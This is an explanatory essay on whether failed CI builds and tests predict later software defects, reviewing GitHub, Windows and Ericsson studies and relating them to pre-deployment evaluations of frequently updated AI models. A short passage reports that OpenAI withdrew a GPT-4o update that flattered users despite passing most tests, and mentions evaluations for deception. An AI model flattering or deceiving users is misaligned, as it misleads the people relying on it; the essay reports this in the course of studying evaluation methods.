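# Whether failed builds and tests predict later software defects, and what this implies for judging updated AI models by pre-deployment evaluations

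## Build failures, later defects and model evaluations: the background

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of automatically building and testing each proposed change to a program before or as it joins the main codebase. Each automated run, called a build, compiles the code where needed, runs the tests, and either passes or fails. CI services keep the results, so researchers can check whether changes that failed at first are linked to bugs found months later. The link is usually weak, and some studies find that failures are associated with fewer later bugs.

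Developers of AI models have a similar problem in judging how well good test results predict a model's behaviour in use. They test each new version before release, and they now change what users get every few weeks. Software engineers have been collecting evidence on the equivalent question about software for much longer.

### What happens to a code change

Suppose a programmer adds a feature while a colleague moves some logic out of a shared function and into every place that calls it. Each change works alone, but the combination breaks because the new feature still calls the function in the old way. The software developer Martin Fowler (2024) uses this example in *Continuous Integration* to show the purpose of CI. With CI, a test fails as soon as the programmer combines the two changes, and the repair takes a few minutes.

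Fowler reserves the term "continuous integration" (CI) for teams whose members merge their work at least once a day. Researchers tend to use it more loosely. In *Initial and Eventual Software Quality Relating to Continuous Integration in GitHub*, Yu, Vasilescu and colleagues (2016) studied projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that used a CI service called Travis-CI. They describe how a change moves through such a project. A contributor copies the project, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes for the project's maintainers to review. The CI service merges the changes into a temporary copy of the project, builds it and runs the tests. The maintainers see the result, read the code and may ask for more work. Every new version of the pull request triggers another build, so one pull request can collect several results before anyone merges it.

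Yu and colleagues sort merged pull requests into those that passed CI, hard failures and soft failures. A hard failure is a pull request that failed CI and that the developers fixed before merging. A soft failure also failed CI, but the maintainers merged it anyway, for instance because a test had timed out for reasons unrelated to the change.

Researchers use the SZZ algorithm to connect a bug, which a user may report months later, with the pull request that caused it. They find the change that fixed the bug, identify the lines it altered, and search the project's history for the change that last wrote those lines. If that earlier change came in through a pull request before the bug report, they attribute the bug to that pull request. The method counts only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and fixed in a traceable way, so a change with no recorded bugs may just be one that few people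 used.

The IEEE Computer Society's guide to software engineering, *SWEBOK v4*, defines the main kinds of tests in a build. A unit test checks one separately testable piece of a program in isolation. An integration test checks whether several pieces work together. A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether the change has broken something that used to work. All of these tests need an oracle, which is a person or mechanism that can decide whether the program behaved correctly.

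### Three questions about a test record

People who ask whether tests "predict" defects can mean quite different things:

1. Do changes that failed at first have more defects later?
2. Does a pass show that few defects remain?
3. Does running the tests prevent defects?

An invented example keeps them apart. A team merges 1,000 changes, of which 100 failed their first build and needed a repair.

| | Later defect | No later defect | Total |
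|---|---|---|---|
| Failed first, then fixed | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Passed first time | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Changes that failed at first are slightly more likely to have defects later than changes that passed (12% against 10%). A 10% defect rate means that a pass gives little reassurance, and passing changes account for 90 of the 102 defective ones. Yet the tests may prevent many defects. If every early failure came from a real fault that users would otherwise have met, 190 changes would have caused problems without tests, instead of 102.

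Changes that failed at first could easily turn out to have fewer later defects than changes that passed. A failure may be a sign of a difficult change or a careless author, which would make later defects more likely, but it may also lead to a careful repair and a closer review, which would make them less likely. If only 5 in 100 of the repaired changes in the example had gone wrong, early failure would predict fewer defects, and the tests would look more useful than before. A part of the program with thorough tests can also have many failed builds simply because its tests catch more problems.

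How much a pass shows depends on how good the tests are. *SWEBOK v4* repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs "but never ... show their absence", because nobody can try every input to a realistic program. Fowler accepts this but still thinks a good set of tests should justify confidence that no significant bug is present. If someone deleted a line or reversed a condition in the code, he thinks at least one test should fail. Engineers can check this roughly by planting small faults and measuring the share that the tests catch, called the mutation score. A pass from tests that catch 90 of 100 planted faults is better evidence than a pass from tests that catch 40, provided the planted faults resemble real ones, which statisticians have doubted.

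Finding out whether testing prevents defects requires comparing projects, or periods, with and without CI. Soares, Sizilio and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development*, reviewed 101 empirical studies and found mostly positive effects, along with some added technical difficulties. Yu and colleagues report from their earlier work that teams using Travis-CI merged more pull requests in a given time without users reporting more defects. These findings are decent evidence that CI works as a practice, but they don't show that an individual pass or failure is a good predictor of later defects.

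### The measures

Studies of test records mostly report one of four numbers.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Spearman correlation uses the same scale but replaces each value with its rank, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree. If four files have 1, 2, 3 and 4 failed builds and 1, 2, 3 and 30 later defects, Spearman is 1 because the orderings match, but Pearson is 0.81 because the last file is far off the line through the others. If the files instead have 1, 2, 3 and 40 failed builds and 3, 2, 1 and 30 later defects, Pearson is 0.99, almost entirely because of the last file, and Spearman is only 0.2. The difference matters in practice because a few files usually hold most of a project's bugs.

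The odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. In the table above, the odds of a later defect are 12 to 88 (0.136) for changes that failed first and 90 to 810 (0.111) for those that passed. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.23. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and a value below 1 would mean that changes that failed first had lower odds. The probability of a defect is 20% higher in the first group (12% rather than 10%), so reading 1.23 as "23% more likely" slightly overstates the increase. The overstatement is larger when defects are common. A rise from 50% to 60% is also a 20% increase, but its odds ratio is 1.5.

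Researchers usually estimate odds ratios with logistic regression, a statistical model that holds other factors fixed, such as the size of the change. They need to control for size because a large change is more likely both to break a build and to contain a bug.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures how well a score separates defective changes from clean ones. The curve plots the share of defective changes correctly flagged at each possible cutoff against the share of clean ones wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly picked defective change scores higher than a randomly picked clean one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. If two defective changes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the defective change scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

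The odds ratio and the AUC can give very different impressions of the same data. In the table of 1,000 changes, the odds ratio is 1.23, but predicting defects from the first build result alone gives an AUC of 0.51, barely better than tossing a coin. Both are correct because changes that fail their first build have slightly higher odds of a later defect, but such failures are so rare that most of the changes that later go wrong pass their first build.

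### How developers test a model

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model's abilities or behaviour that its developer, or someone the developer invites, runs before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) contains one of the plainer lists of such tests. The company published it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had done well on most of them.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, typically on large fixed sets of mathematics or programming problems. Safety evaluations check whether it helps malicious users do harm, and how it answers in high-stakes conversations, such as ones about suicide. Behaviour evaluations cover its conduct in ordinary use, including whether it flatters people, invents facts or deceives. As of May 2025, OpenAI required a model to pass its safety evaluations before release. It used its tests for invented facts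 and deception mostly to track progress, though it promised to start treating bad behaviour as a reason to stop a launch. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model and judge how it felt to use, in what it called "vibe checks".

In red teaming, people act as adversaries and look for ways to make the model misbehave. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, suggests using red teaming to find problems that benchmarks can then measure systematically. The brief also distinguishes tests of the most harm a model could do with its safeguards off from tests with the safeguards on. A third type, the uplift study, gives one group of people the model and another group only a web search, then compares how far each gets with steps of a dangerous task.

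The forum recommends repeating safeguard tests, which software engineers would call regression testing, whenever the developer trains the model further, changes its training data or safeguards, gives it a new tool, or builds it into a larger system.

The last checks involve real users. In a small A/B test, OpenAI gives some users the new model and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. A staged release opens the model to one group after another. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, that model went first to selected organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* attributes this to the model's hacking ability. Software companies have long done something similar with alpha tests, in which a small chosen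 group tries the product, and beta tests, which use a larger, more representative group.

For a model, the counterpart of a later defect is usually a misbehaviour rate, which is the share of the model's responses in real use that a fixed grading procedure marks as a given kind of failure. The main question for models is whether a pass shows that few failures remain. Comparing early failures with early passes requires many cases. Yu and colleagues had thousands of pull requests, but a single AI company makes only about twenty model updates a year.

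### How often models change

Twenty updates is a small sample for statistics, but it is a lot to keep up with for anyone maintaining a test record. A model update here means any change to what users receive, such as new weights (the numbers a model learns in training), a new system prompt (the standing instructions a company places before each conversation) or new serving software. The table lists some of the changes OpenAI made in 2026. Most come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and those from October onwards come from *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects such notices.

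| Date in 2026 | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Less thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking | Setting |
| 22 January | More conversational personality for GPT-5.2 Instant | System prompt |
| 10 February | More measured answers from GPT-5.2 Instant | Update under the same name |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | New model |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Thinking | New model |
| 16 March | Fewer teaser phrases from GPT-5.3 Instant | Update under the same name |
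| 28 May | Easier-to-read answers from GPT-5.5 Instant | Update under the same name |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | New model |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | New model |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | New model |
| 29 October | Shorter, less flattering answers from GPT-6 for some users | Update under the same name |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | New models |

OpenAI first revised GPT-5.3 Instant 13 days after launch. The January change to thinking time also accidentally lowered one setting, which OpenAI did not restore until 4 February. Even models that last longer are in use only briefly by the standards of defect research. Yu and colleagues allowed six months after each merge for bugs to appear, whereas OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from general use in ChatGPT on 23 December, five and a half months after launch.

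Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, updates them at a similar pace. It released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two changes made between those releases, neither of which altered the model's weights. One changed how much the model reasons by default in Anthropic's coding tool, and the other changed how the tool stores the model's earlier reasoning.

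A developer can change a model's system prompt without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the page where the company publishes that model's prompts, has versions dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November. The October version added rules on medicine doses for children, and the November version added instructions for helping people decide how to vote. A parent who asked Opus 5 about a dose in August and again in November would have been using the same named model under different instructions.

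These prompts apply to Anthropic's website and phone apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that the updates do not apply to the API, the interface programmers use to reach the models from other software. The published text may also be incomplete. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about its instructions in September 2026, the model described further sections on memory, search and file creation that Anthropic had not published. A model's account of its own prompt is imperfect evidence, but if this one is right, an outside tester using the published prompt would be testing something slightly different from what users have.

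## A study of pull requests in 87 GitHub projects

Yu and colleagues checked whether pull requests that fail CI at first have more bugs later, and their study still seems to be the most direct published answer. Pull requests that failed CI and needed a repair went on to have slightly more bugs than comparable ones that passed. The difference is too small to be much use for predicting which pull requests will have bugs.

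### The data

The team started with 246 popular projects that used Travis-CI, with histories running up to 11 October 2014. They needed projects with decent bug records to study later bugs, so they kept only those with more than 100 issue reports, over half of them labelled by type. They also required at least 23.3% of a project's bug reports to be linked to the commit (a saved set of edits) that fixed the bug. This left 87 projects and 44,193 pull requests, each containing one or more commits.

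The comparison of early failures with later bugs uses about a quarter of these pull requests. Yu and colleagues dropped those that changed no source code or never reached the main branch. They counted a bug only if somebody reported it within six months of the merge, because bugs that appear later may have other causes. They also dropped pull requests merged in the last six months of the data, since users had not yet had the full six months to report bugs. That left 10,932 merged pull requests from 64 projects. The study also leaves out code that developers with write access push to a project without a pull request.

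### Tracing bugs to pull requests

The study depends on the SZZ algorithm linking each bug to the right pull request. Yu and colleagues searched commit messages for phrases such as "fix #521", which developers write to identify the report a commit deals with. They checked that the report existed and had a bug label, and that the commit changed source code. They then traced the faulty lines with "git blame", a command that lists the last commit to change each line of a file.

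In the paper's example, the fix for bug 521 changes three lines, one from pull request 1 and two from pull request 2. A developer wrote the line in pull request 1 before anyone reported the bug, but the maintainers merged it only afterwards, so it can't have caused the reported problem. The method therefore attributes the bug to pull request 2 alone.

SZZ flags some commits that didn't introduce a bug and misses some that did. *AgentSZZ* (2026) explains that the wrong commits get flagged because some of the changes SZZ finds don't affect how the program behaves. For example, the last person to edit a faulty line may have changed only its spacing. To study SZZ's errors, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *SZZBench*, built 279 artificial project histories in which they knew which commits introduced the bugs, and ran four SZZ tools on them in nine configurations. In 14 of the histories, the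 fix only added code, and none of the tools flagged any commit. If a function crashes on an empty list, for example, the natural fix is to add a check for empty lists, which leaves SZZ with no old line to trace. Artificial histories can't show how common such fixes are in real projects, but forgetting a special case is not an unusual mistake.

SZZ does moderately well on real projects. *LLM4SZZ* (2025) reports that the best of several older versions of SZZ had an F1 score of 0.62 on C projects from GitHub. F1 combines the share of flagged commits that had introduced bugs with the share of bug-introducing commits that the method flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

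Bug report labels are another source of error. For *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code* (2025), researchers read 1,477 bug reports and judged that only 516 (35%) described real bugs. Yu and colleagues partly guarded against this by also requiring a linked fix that changed source code, which should exclude most misunderstandings by users. But a project could meet their threshold for linked fixes even if more than three-quarters of its reported bugs had no linked fix and so were not counted.

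If these errors are about as common among pull requests that failed CI as among those that passed, they make the two groups look more alike than they are. The true link between early failures and later bugs could then be somewhat stronger than the one in the paper.

### Failures and bugs in the same files

Before comparing pull requests, the team measured how concentrated CI failures and later bugs were in particular files. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every file has the same number of bugs and close to 1 if a single file has nearly all of them. The median project had a Gini of 0.867 for CI failures and 0.864 for later bugs, whereas the most unequal countries reach about 0.6 for income. In ipython, a tool for working interactively in Python, the 5% of the 639 source files with the most CI failures accounted for about half of all the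 failures, and the 5% with the most bugs accounted for about half of all the bugs.

A project's two Gini coefficients could match even if five files caused half of its CI failures and five different files caused half of its bugs. To check for overlap, Yu and colleagues ranked each project's files by CI failures and by later bugs, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The average over the 87 projects was 0.387, and individual projects ranged from about 0 to 0.859. Only 19 projects reached 0.6, the team's threshold for a fairly strong relationship.

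A correlation of 0.387 means that one ranking accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other (0.387 squared). Even that probably overstates the link between CI failures and bugs, because part of the correlation may reflect how often files changed, which the file-level comparison doesn't adjust for. A file that no pull request changed can have neither a CI failure nor a traced bug, so all such files tie for last in both rankings. Files that developers edit constantly have more chances to collect both.

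### Failures and bugs in the same pull requests

For pull requests, the team did adjust for such things. They used a logistic regression with a separate background bug rate for each project and controls for eleven other factors, including project size, lines added and the experience of the pull request's author. The table shows how each CI result relates to the odds of a later bug. The intervals are rough 95% ranges calculated from the paper's standard errors.

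| CI result | Pull requests | Share | Odds ratio for a later bug | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 8,891 | 81.3% | 1 (baseline) | |
| Hard failure (fixed before merging) | 1,281 | 11.7% | 1.315 | 1.06 to 1.63 |
| Soft failure (merged without a fix) | 760 | 7.0% | 1.144 | 0.82 to 1.59 |

Only the result for hard failures is statistically significant. But the intervals for hard and soft failures overlap for most of their length, and 760 soft failures are too few to tell whether soft failures are less of a warning than hard ones.

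Yu and colleagues picked ten soft failures at random and read the logs and discussions. All ten had causes outside the new code, such as a bug in another module or a crashed service. In one case the tests timed out on Travis-CI but passed on the maintainer's own machine, so the maintainer merged the change. Ignoring the failure was reasonable in cases like these, and such failures probably predict little about later defects.

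The paper correctly reports in some places that pull requests with hard failures have "31.5% greater odds" of a later bug, but elsewhere it incorrectly calls them "31.5% more likely" to have one. If 15% of passing pull requests have a later bug, their odds are 15 to 85, or 0.176. Multiplying by 1.315 gives odds of 0.232, or a probability of 18.8%. A hard failure therefore raises the chance of a bug by 3.8 percentage points, or about 26% in relative terms. The uncertainty matters more than this distinction, because across the interval in the table, a 15% rate could become anything from just under 16% to a little over 22%.

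In the same regression, doubling the number of lines a pull request adds multiplies the odds of a later bug by about 1.30, roughly as much as a hard failure does. A tenfold increase multiplies the odds by about 2.4.

This explains why CI results barely improved prediction. The team's model had an AUC of 87.22% without any CI information, and adding the CI result and four other CI measures raised it to 87.30%. The model with CI measures would correctly rank about eight more pairs out of 10,000, where each pair has one buggy and one clean pull request. The team used the AUC to check how well the model fitted the data. Extra variables usually improve the fit a little even when they are useless, so the real gain may be even smaller.

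Hard failures are also too rare to account for many bugs. At the rates assumed above, about 1,334 of the 8,891 passing pull requests would have later bugs, as would about 241 of the 1,281 hard failures. A maintainer who re-reviewed every hard failure and found every bug in them would still miss about 85% of the buggy pull requests in these two groups.

The regression may slightly understate how informative the CI result is. A failed build often starts a discussion and leads the pull request's author to write more code, and the regression adjusts for the number of comments and added lines. Some of the CI result's predictive value may therefore be attributed to those factors. The AUC comparison still shows that the CI record adds almost nothing for someone who already knows a pull request's size, history and review discussion.

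### Past failures and past bugs

Yu and colleagues built a second model, with 21,119 pull requests, to predict whether a pull request would pass CI or be a hard failure. Together, the two models show how different kinds of past problems in the files that a pull request changes predict different kinds of new problems.

| History of the changed files | Odds ratio for a new hard failure | Odds ratio for a later bug |
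|---|---|---|
| More past CI failures | 1.175 | 1.010 (not significant) |
| More past bugs | 1.024 (not significant) | 1.273 |

Each number is for an increase by a factor of about 2.7, the unit the regression uses for counts. Changing files with five past bugs rather than none raises the odds of a later bug by about 78%, while changing files with five past CI failures rather than none raises them by about 2%. Past bugs and past CI failures each predict more of the same but help little in predicting the other.

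Pull requests that change frequently edited files are less likely to fail CI but more likely to have later bugs. Core team members' pull requests fail CI less often than outsiders' (odds ratio 0.729), but the study found no clear difference in later bugs. The length of the CI run was the strongest predictor of a CI failure, probably because longer runs usually include more tests.

These differences are awkward for researchers who use build results as a stand-in for defects. For example, *Continuous Defect Prediction* (2017) presents a data set for finding defect-prone changes, with build failure as the outcome to predict. A model trained this way could predict broken builds very well and still be poor at finding the changes that users will complain about.

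### Why repaired changes still had bugs

To understand why CI failures were only weakly linked to later bugs, the team read 50 hard failures from five well-known projects. From each project, they chose five with later bugs and five without. Many of the CI failures were simple mistakes. One ipython contributor renamed a variable on three lines and forgot a fourth. Another contributor used a name that no longer exists in Python 3, so the tests passed on older versions of Python and failed on newer ones. Some failures only concerned coding style. Fixing problems like these gives little evidence of whether the rest of the change is sound.

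Yu and colleagues name missing tests as the main reason for later bugs, especially when a pull request adds or extends a feature. In one of their cases, a contributor improved a text-processing function in pydata's data-analysis library. CI caught a mistake in how the new code handled empty text, and the contributor corrected it. A month after the merge, developers reported that the function crashed on time series. Correcting the first mistake had not revealed this bug, and no test had covered time series. The developers added tests along with the fix.

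Latendresse, Abdalkareem and colleagues (2021), in *How Effective is Continuous Integration in Indicating Single-Statement Bugs?*, started instead from 318 known bugs in 14 Java projects, each of which a developer later fixed by changing a single statement. They looked at the builds from when the bugs first appeared, but only 64 of the commits that introduced the bugs had a recorded build. Of those builds, 41 passed, 5 failed and 18 stopped with an error. They found another 18 failures among the last builds before each fix. They inspected all 23 failed builds by hand and found that none had failed because of the bug. The tests that failed had not run the faulty code.

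These figures don't fairly measure how many bugs CI catches, because every bug in the sample had already reached the project's history, and many bugs that developers caught earlier would have left no trace there. But the sample does illustrate why failures and later bugs may be so weakly related. A build can fail for one reason while a bug sits in code that no test covers.

The second cause Yu and colleagues found was a change in something the code depends on. For example, the numerical library numpy failed to build with an early version of Python 3.4. The team argues that CI can hardly prevent this kind of bug, because the new version doesn't exist when the tests run. That seems right in general, but an automatic style check might have caught the numpy bug, because the code declared a variable in a place that numpy's own coding standard already prohibited.

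Fixing faults before merging also weakens the link, because users can't report faults that developers have already fixed. How much each explanation contributes is unclear. All 50 pull requests had failed CI, so there was no comparison with ones that passed. Four of the five projects were Python tools for scientific computing and data analysis.

### Weaknesses in the CI record

The study counts a compiler error and a failed test as the same kind of failure. A compiler error usually stops a program from being built, so it is less likely to be related to a subtle bug that users find months later. If many of the failures were compiler errors, they would hide a stronger link between failed tests and bugs.

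Yu and colleagues give two estimates of the share of failed pull requests that include a test failure, both based on informal checks. Early in the paper they estimate about 45%, but near the end they put the share in a sample at more than 80%. *An Empirical Study of Continuous Integration Failures in TravisTorrent* reports a share between these two, with 829 test failures among 1,187 CI failures (about 70%) from a public collection of Travis-CI records.

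The choice of estimate makes a noticeable difference. Suppose that only test failures are connected with later bugs, and that 15% of passing pull requests are followed by one. The average for hard failures is then 18.8%, as before. To produce that average, test failures would need a bug rate of about 23.5% if they make up 45% of hard failures, or about 19.8% if they make up 80%. A failed test would be a fairly useful warning at 23.5% but not at 19.8%.

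Some early failures are also missing from the data. Some contributors withdrew a failed pull request, improved it and resubmitted it under a new number, so the second attempt looks like a change that passed the first time. Other CI failures came from a broken or outdated test rather than from the new code. The team believes both problems were uncommon.

The six-month limit excludes some real bugs too. In the Java projects that Latendresse and colleagues studied, about 22% of the single-statement bugs stayed in the code for more than six months before somebody fixed them. That figure measures the time until a fix, and a user may report a bug long before then, but the limit probably still makes some pull requests appear to have fewer bugs than they did.

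Most of these problems would tend to hide a link rather than create one, so 1.315 may be an underestimate. They don't account for the much larger effect of past bugs, since the study measures both effects against the same imperfect list of later bugs.

### Evidence from larger units of software

No one seems to have directly replicated the study. The most similar work relates test or build failures to later defects in units larger than a pull request, where the link sometimes looks stronger.

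Herzig (2014), in *Using Pre-Release Test Failures to Build Early Post-Release Defect Prediction Models*, followed code changes in Windows 8 through Microsoft's pre-release tests. For binaries (compiled files that each combine hundreds of source files), the best test measures had a Spearman correlation of 0.44 with the number of defects Microsoft fixed after release. For individual source files, the best correlation was only 0.16, well below the average in the GitHub projects. A model based on test measures had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.48 for one based on the number of defects found before release.

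Herzig's result for test records is far better than a gain of 0.08 percentage points, but the two studies made different comparisons. Herzig compared the test record with a single weak alternative, while Yu and colleagues measured what CI adds to a model that already includes size, recent activity and past bugs. The Windows results might have looked less impressive against a stronger alternative. Herzig reports that an earlier model for Windows Vista, which used only the amount of code change, found 80% of the defective binaries, and 79% of its warnings were correct. Herzig's best model found 70%, and 81% of its warnings were correct.

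Herzig also separated real test failures from false alarms, which the GitHub study did not do. Surprisingly, later defects in binaries correlated more strongly with the number of testing stages that had a false alarm (0.44) than with the number that had a real failure (0.36). Herzig's explanation is that engineers lose confidence in unreliable tests and then overlook real problems. Another possibility is that frequently changed code has more defects and also goes through more testing, so it collects more failures of every kind. Herzig notes that many of the test measures rise with the amount of change.

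The closest later study, *Investigating the Impact of Continuous Integration Practices on the Productivity and Quality* (Santos, da Costa and Kulesza, 2022), compared whole projects, using two years of data from each of 90 GitHub projects. Projects with build failures on fewer days had fewer bug reports. According to the main part of the study's model, a project with failures on 10% of days would have about 7% fewer bug reports than a similar one with failures on 20% of days.

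But projects that took longer to repair a broken build also had fewer bug reports, which most engineers wouldn't expect. Santos and colleagues suspect that slow repairs are a sign of a quiet project with few users to report bugs. If so, the number of bug reports depends on a project's popularity as well as its quality, and popularity may also partly explain the result for build failures. Comparing projects also can't show whether the bugs came from the changes that failed.

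Soares, da Costa and Kulesza (2023), in *Continuous Integration and Software Quality*, avoided one of these problems by comparing 74 projects that used CI with 74 that didn't. They concluded that CI affects the number of bug reports both directly and by changing how developers communicate. Like the earlier studies of adopting CI, theirs doesn't show whether a particular failure predicts later defects.

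### Pull requests written by AI

The age of the GitHub data is a growing problem because AI agents now write some pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 pull requests by five AI coding agents in 489 popular Python projects. It uses bug-introducing commits to compare 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

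An agent may write tests, run them and fix the problems before it opens a pull request, so its early failures never reach the CI record. The early failures of contributors who resubmitted their work in 2014 were also missing from the record, but agents could hide failures on a far larger scale. If an agent that tests its work this way still has a hard failure, a fault got past its own tests, which may be a worse sign than a person's forgotten variable name.

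Nobody seems to have tested this yet. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers the first half of the question, finding that each additional failed CI check lowered the odds of maintainers merging an agent's pull request by about 15%. Its outcome measure is whether pull requests were merged, so it can't show whether the failed ones that maintainers accepted had more bugs afterwards. Combining CI results like these with the bug tracing that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used would update the 2016 comparison.

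## Telephone exchange software at Ericsson: three studies with conflicting results

In the GitHub and Windows studies, software that had more trouble in testing generally had somewhat more defects later. In an earlier study of telephone exchange software from the Swedish company Ericsson, the parts of the program with the most faults in testing were instead among those with the fewest after release. Researchers have since repeated the study twice on other Ericsson products, and both times the parts with many faults in testing tended to have more faults later.

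The three studies counted defects, which they call faults, in each module. A module is a self-contained part of the program, often with thousands of lines. None of the studies used builds or pull requests.

### The original study

Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, studied two successive releases of a switching system, the software that connects telephone calls. They randomly sampled modules that were new or had changed. The sample had 140 modules with 1,669 faults from the first release and 246 modules with 3,646 faults from the second.

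Ericsson tested this kind of software in stages. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) describes the stages for a later product. Local development teams run function tests on their own modules in a simulated environment. A central team then combines the modules and runs system tests. Another team connects the system to a network for site tests before the product goes into operation. Fenton and Ohlsson counted faults found in function and system tests as pre-release ("early faults" below) and faults found in site tests and the first year of operation as post-release ("later faults").

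In the first release, 93% of the early faults were in modules that had no later faults, and in the second release 77% were. Fenton and Ohlsson called this their most surprising and important result. The modules with the most later faults had also been among those with the fewest faults in testing.

This was awkward for other researchers, who often measured quality by fault density (faults per thousand lines of code), usually counting faults found in testing. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, argue that for a single module this measure is "worse than nothing", since a high value is more likely to reflect extensive testing than poor code. Many researchers had also checked their measures of code complexity against faults found in testing. If modules with more faults in testing tend to have fewer in use, a complexity measure that passes this check could be bad at finding the modules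 that will cause users trouble.

### How to read the 93%

The 93% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how many modules had later faults. In the first release, all of the later faults were in 10% of the modules, which made up 12% of the code. The other modules made up 88% of the code, so they would have had about 88% of the early faults even if early and later faults were unrelated.

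The comparison is therefore between 93% of the early faults and 88% of the code. The modules with later faults made up the other 12% of the code but had only 7% of the early faults, a little over half as many per line as the rest. This inverse link comes from about 14 modules, and a few modules usually have most of a system's faults, so a gap of this size could be due to chance.

The second release may be better evidence, because it had more modules and more later faults. The scatter plot in Fenton and Neil's *Software Metrics and Risk* (1999) also gives some support. They point out that testing had found no faults in the modules that later had the most.

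### The two replications

*A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) repeated the analysis on three successive projects. Only 36%, 29% and 13% of the early faults were in modules with no later faults. Galinac Grbac and colleagues then studied five releases of software for a mobile switching centre, which handles calls in a 3G phone network. The corresponding percentages were 26%, 10%, 3%, 25% and 2%.

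These percentages need the same adjustment as the 93%, so the table compares them with the share of the code in the same modules. The code shares are calculated from figures that Galinac Grbac and colleagues give for all three studies, except that their summary has none for the second release in the original study.

| Study | Release or project | Share of code in modules with no later faults | Share of early faults in those modules |
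|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | 1 | 88% | 93% |
| | 2 | not given | 77% |
| Andersson and Runeson | 1 | 68% | 36% |
| | 2 | 59% | 29% |
| | 3 | 30% | 13% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 1 | 50% | 26% |
| | 2 | 12% | 10% |
| | 3 | 8% | 3% |
| | 4 | 50% | 25% |
| | 5 | 12% | 2% |

If early and later faults were unrelated, the two percentages in each row would be about the same. In all eight rows from the replications, modules with no later faults had a smaller share of the early faults than of the code. Modules with later faults had about 1.2 to 7 times as many early faults per line as those without.

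So the studies disagree about the direction of the link, but the gap between 93% and 2% exaggerates their disagreement. Much of that gap arises because later faults were in only 12% of the code in one case and in 88% of it in the other.

Faults were concentrated in a small share of modules in all three studies. The 20% of modules with the most early faults had 60% of those faults in the original study, 63% to 70% in the first replication and 63% to 80% in the second. Most of the later faults were also in a small share of modules in every study. The results conflict only on whether the modules with the most early faults were also the ones with the most later faults.

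### Tests agree best with other tests

Galinac Grbac and colleagues also calculated Pearson correlations between the numbers of faults that each module had at different stages.

| Release | Function-test and system-test faults | All early faults and site-test faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

In every release, faults found in the two rounds of testing correlated more strongly with each other than they did, combined, with site-test faults. The correlations in the second column also vary far more. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in site-test faults, and one of 0.88 for about 77%. A manager who relied on early faults to find the troublesome modules would have done well in the fifth release and badly in the first.

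Galinac Grbac and colleagues acknowledge that the modules with the most faults have too much influence on their results. Module size is a less serious worry than in the GitHub study. It correlated only weakly with faults here (0.02 to 0.38), so size alone can't produce correlations of 0.7 or 0.8. The amount of new or changed code might explain more of those higher correlations, which aren't adjusted for it.

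The original study found less agreement even between the two rounds of testing. In its second release, the modules with half of the system-test faults had only 25% of the function-test faults. In the five later releases, that share was between 48% and 63%.

### Different definitions of a later fault

The three studies counted different faults as post-release. Fenton and Ohlsson counted faults from site tests and a full year of operation, while Andersson and Runeson counted faults from site tests and only the first months of operation. Galinac Grbac and colleagues had no faults from operation, so they counted only those from site tests.

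Site testing is another round of testing by professionals before the product goes into service. The correlations in the second replication therefore show how well two rounds of testing predict a third, not how well they predict faults in operation. In the original study, faults in operation made up about three-quarters of later faults in the first release (0.20 of 0.27 per thousand lines) and about a third in the second (0.20 of 0.63).

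The missing faults could reverse the result, although Galinac Grbac and colleagues argue that they can't undermine it. They point out correctly that a fault found in operation can only take a module off the list of clean ones, so it can only lower percentages such as 26%. But the clean modules' share of the code would fall too. In their first release, the clean modules made up 50% of the code and had 26% of the early faults. Suppose that operation had revealed faults in barely tested modules that made up 30% of the code and had 2% of the early faults. The remaining clean modules would make up 20% of the code and have 24% of the early faults. They would then have more than their share of early faults, so the link would be inverse.

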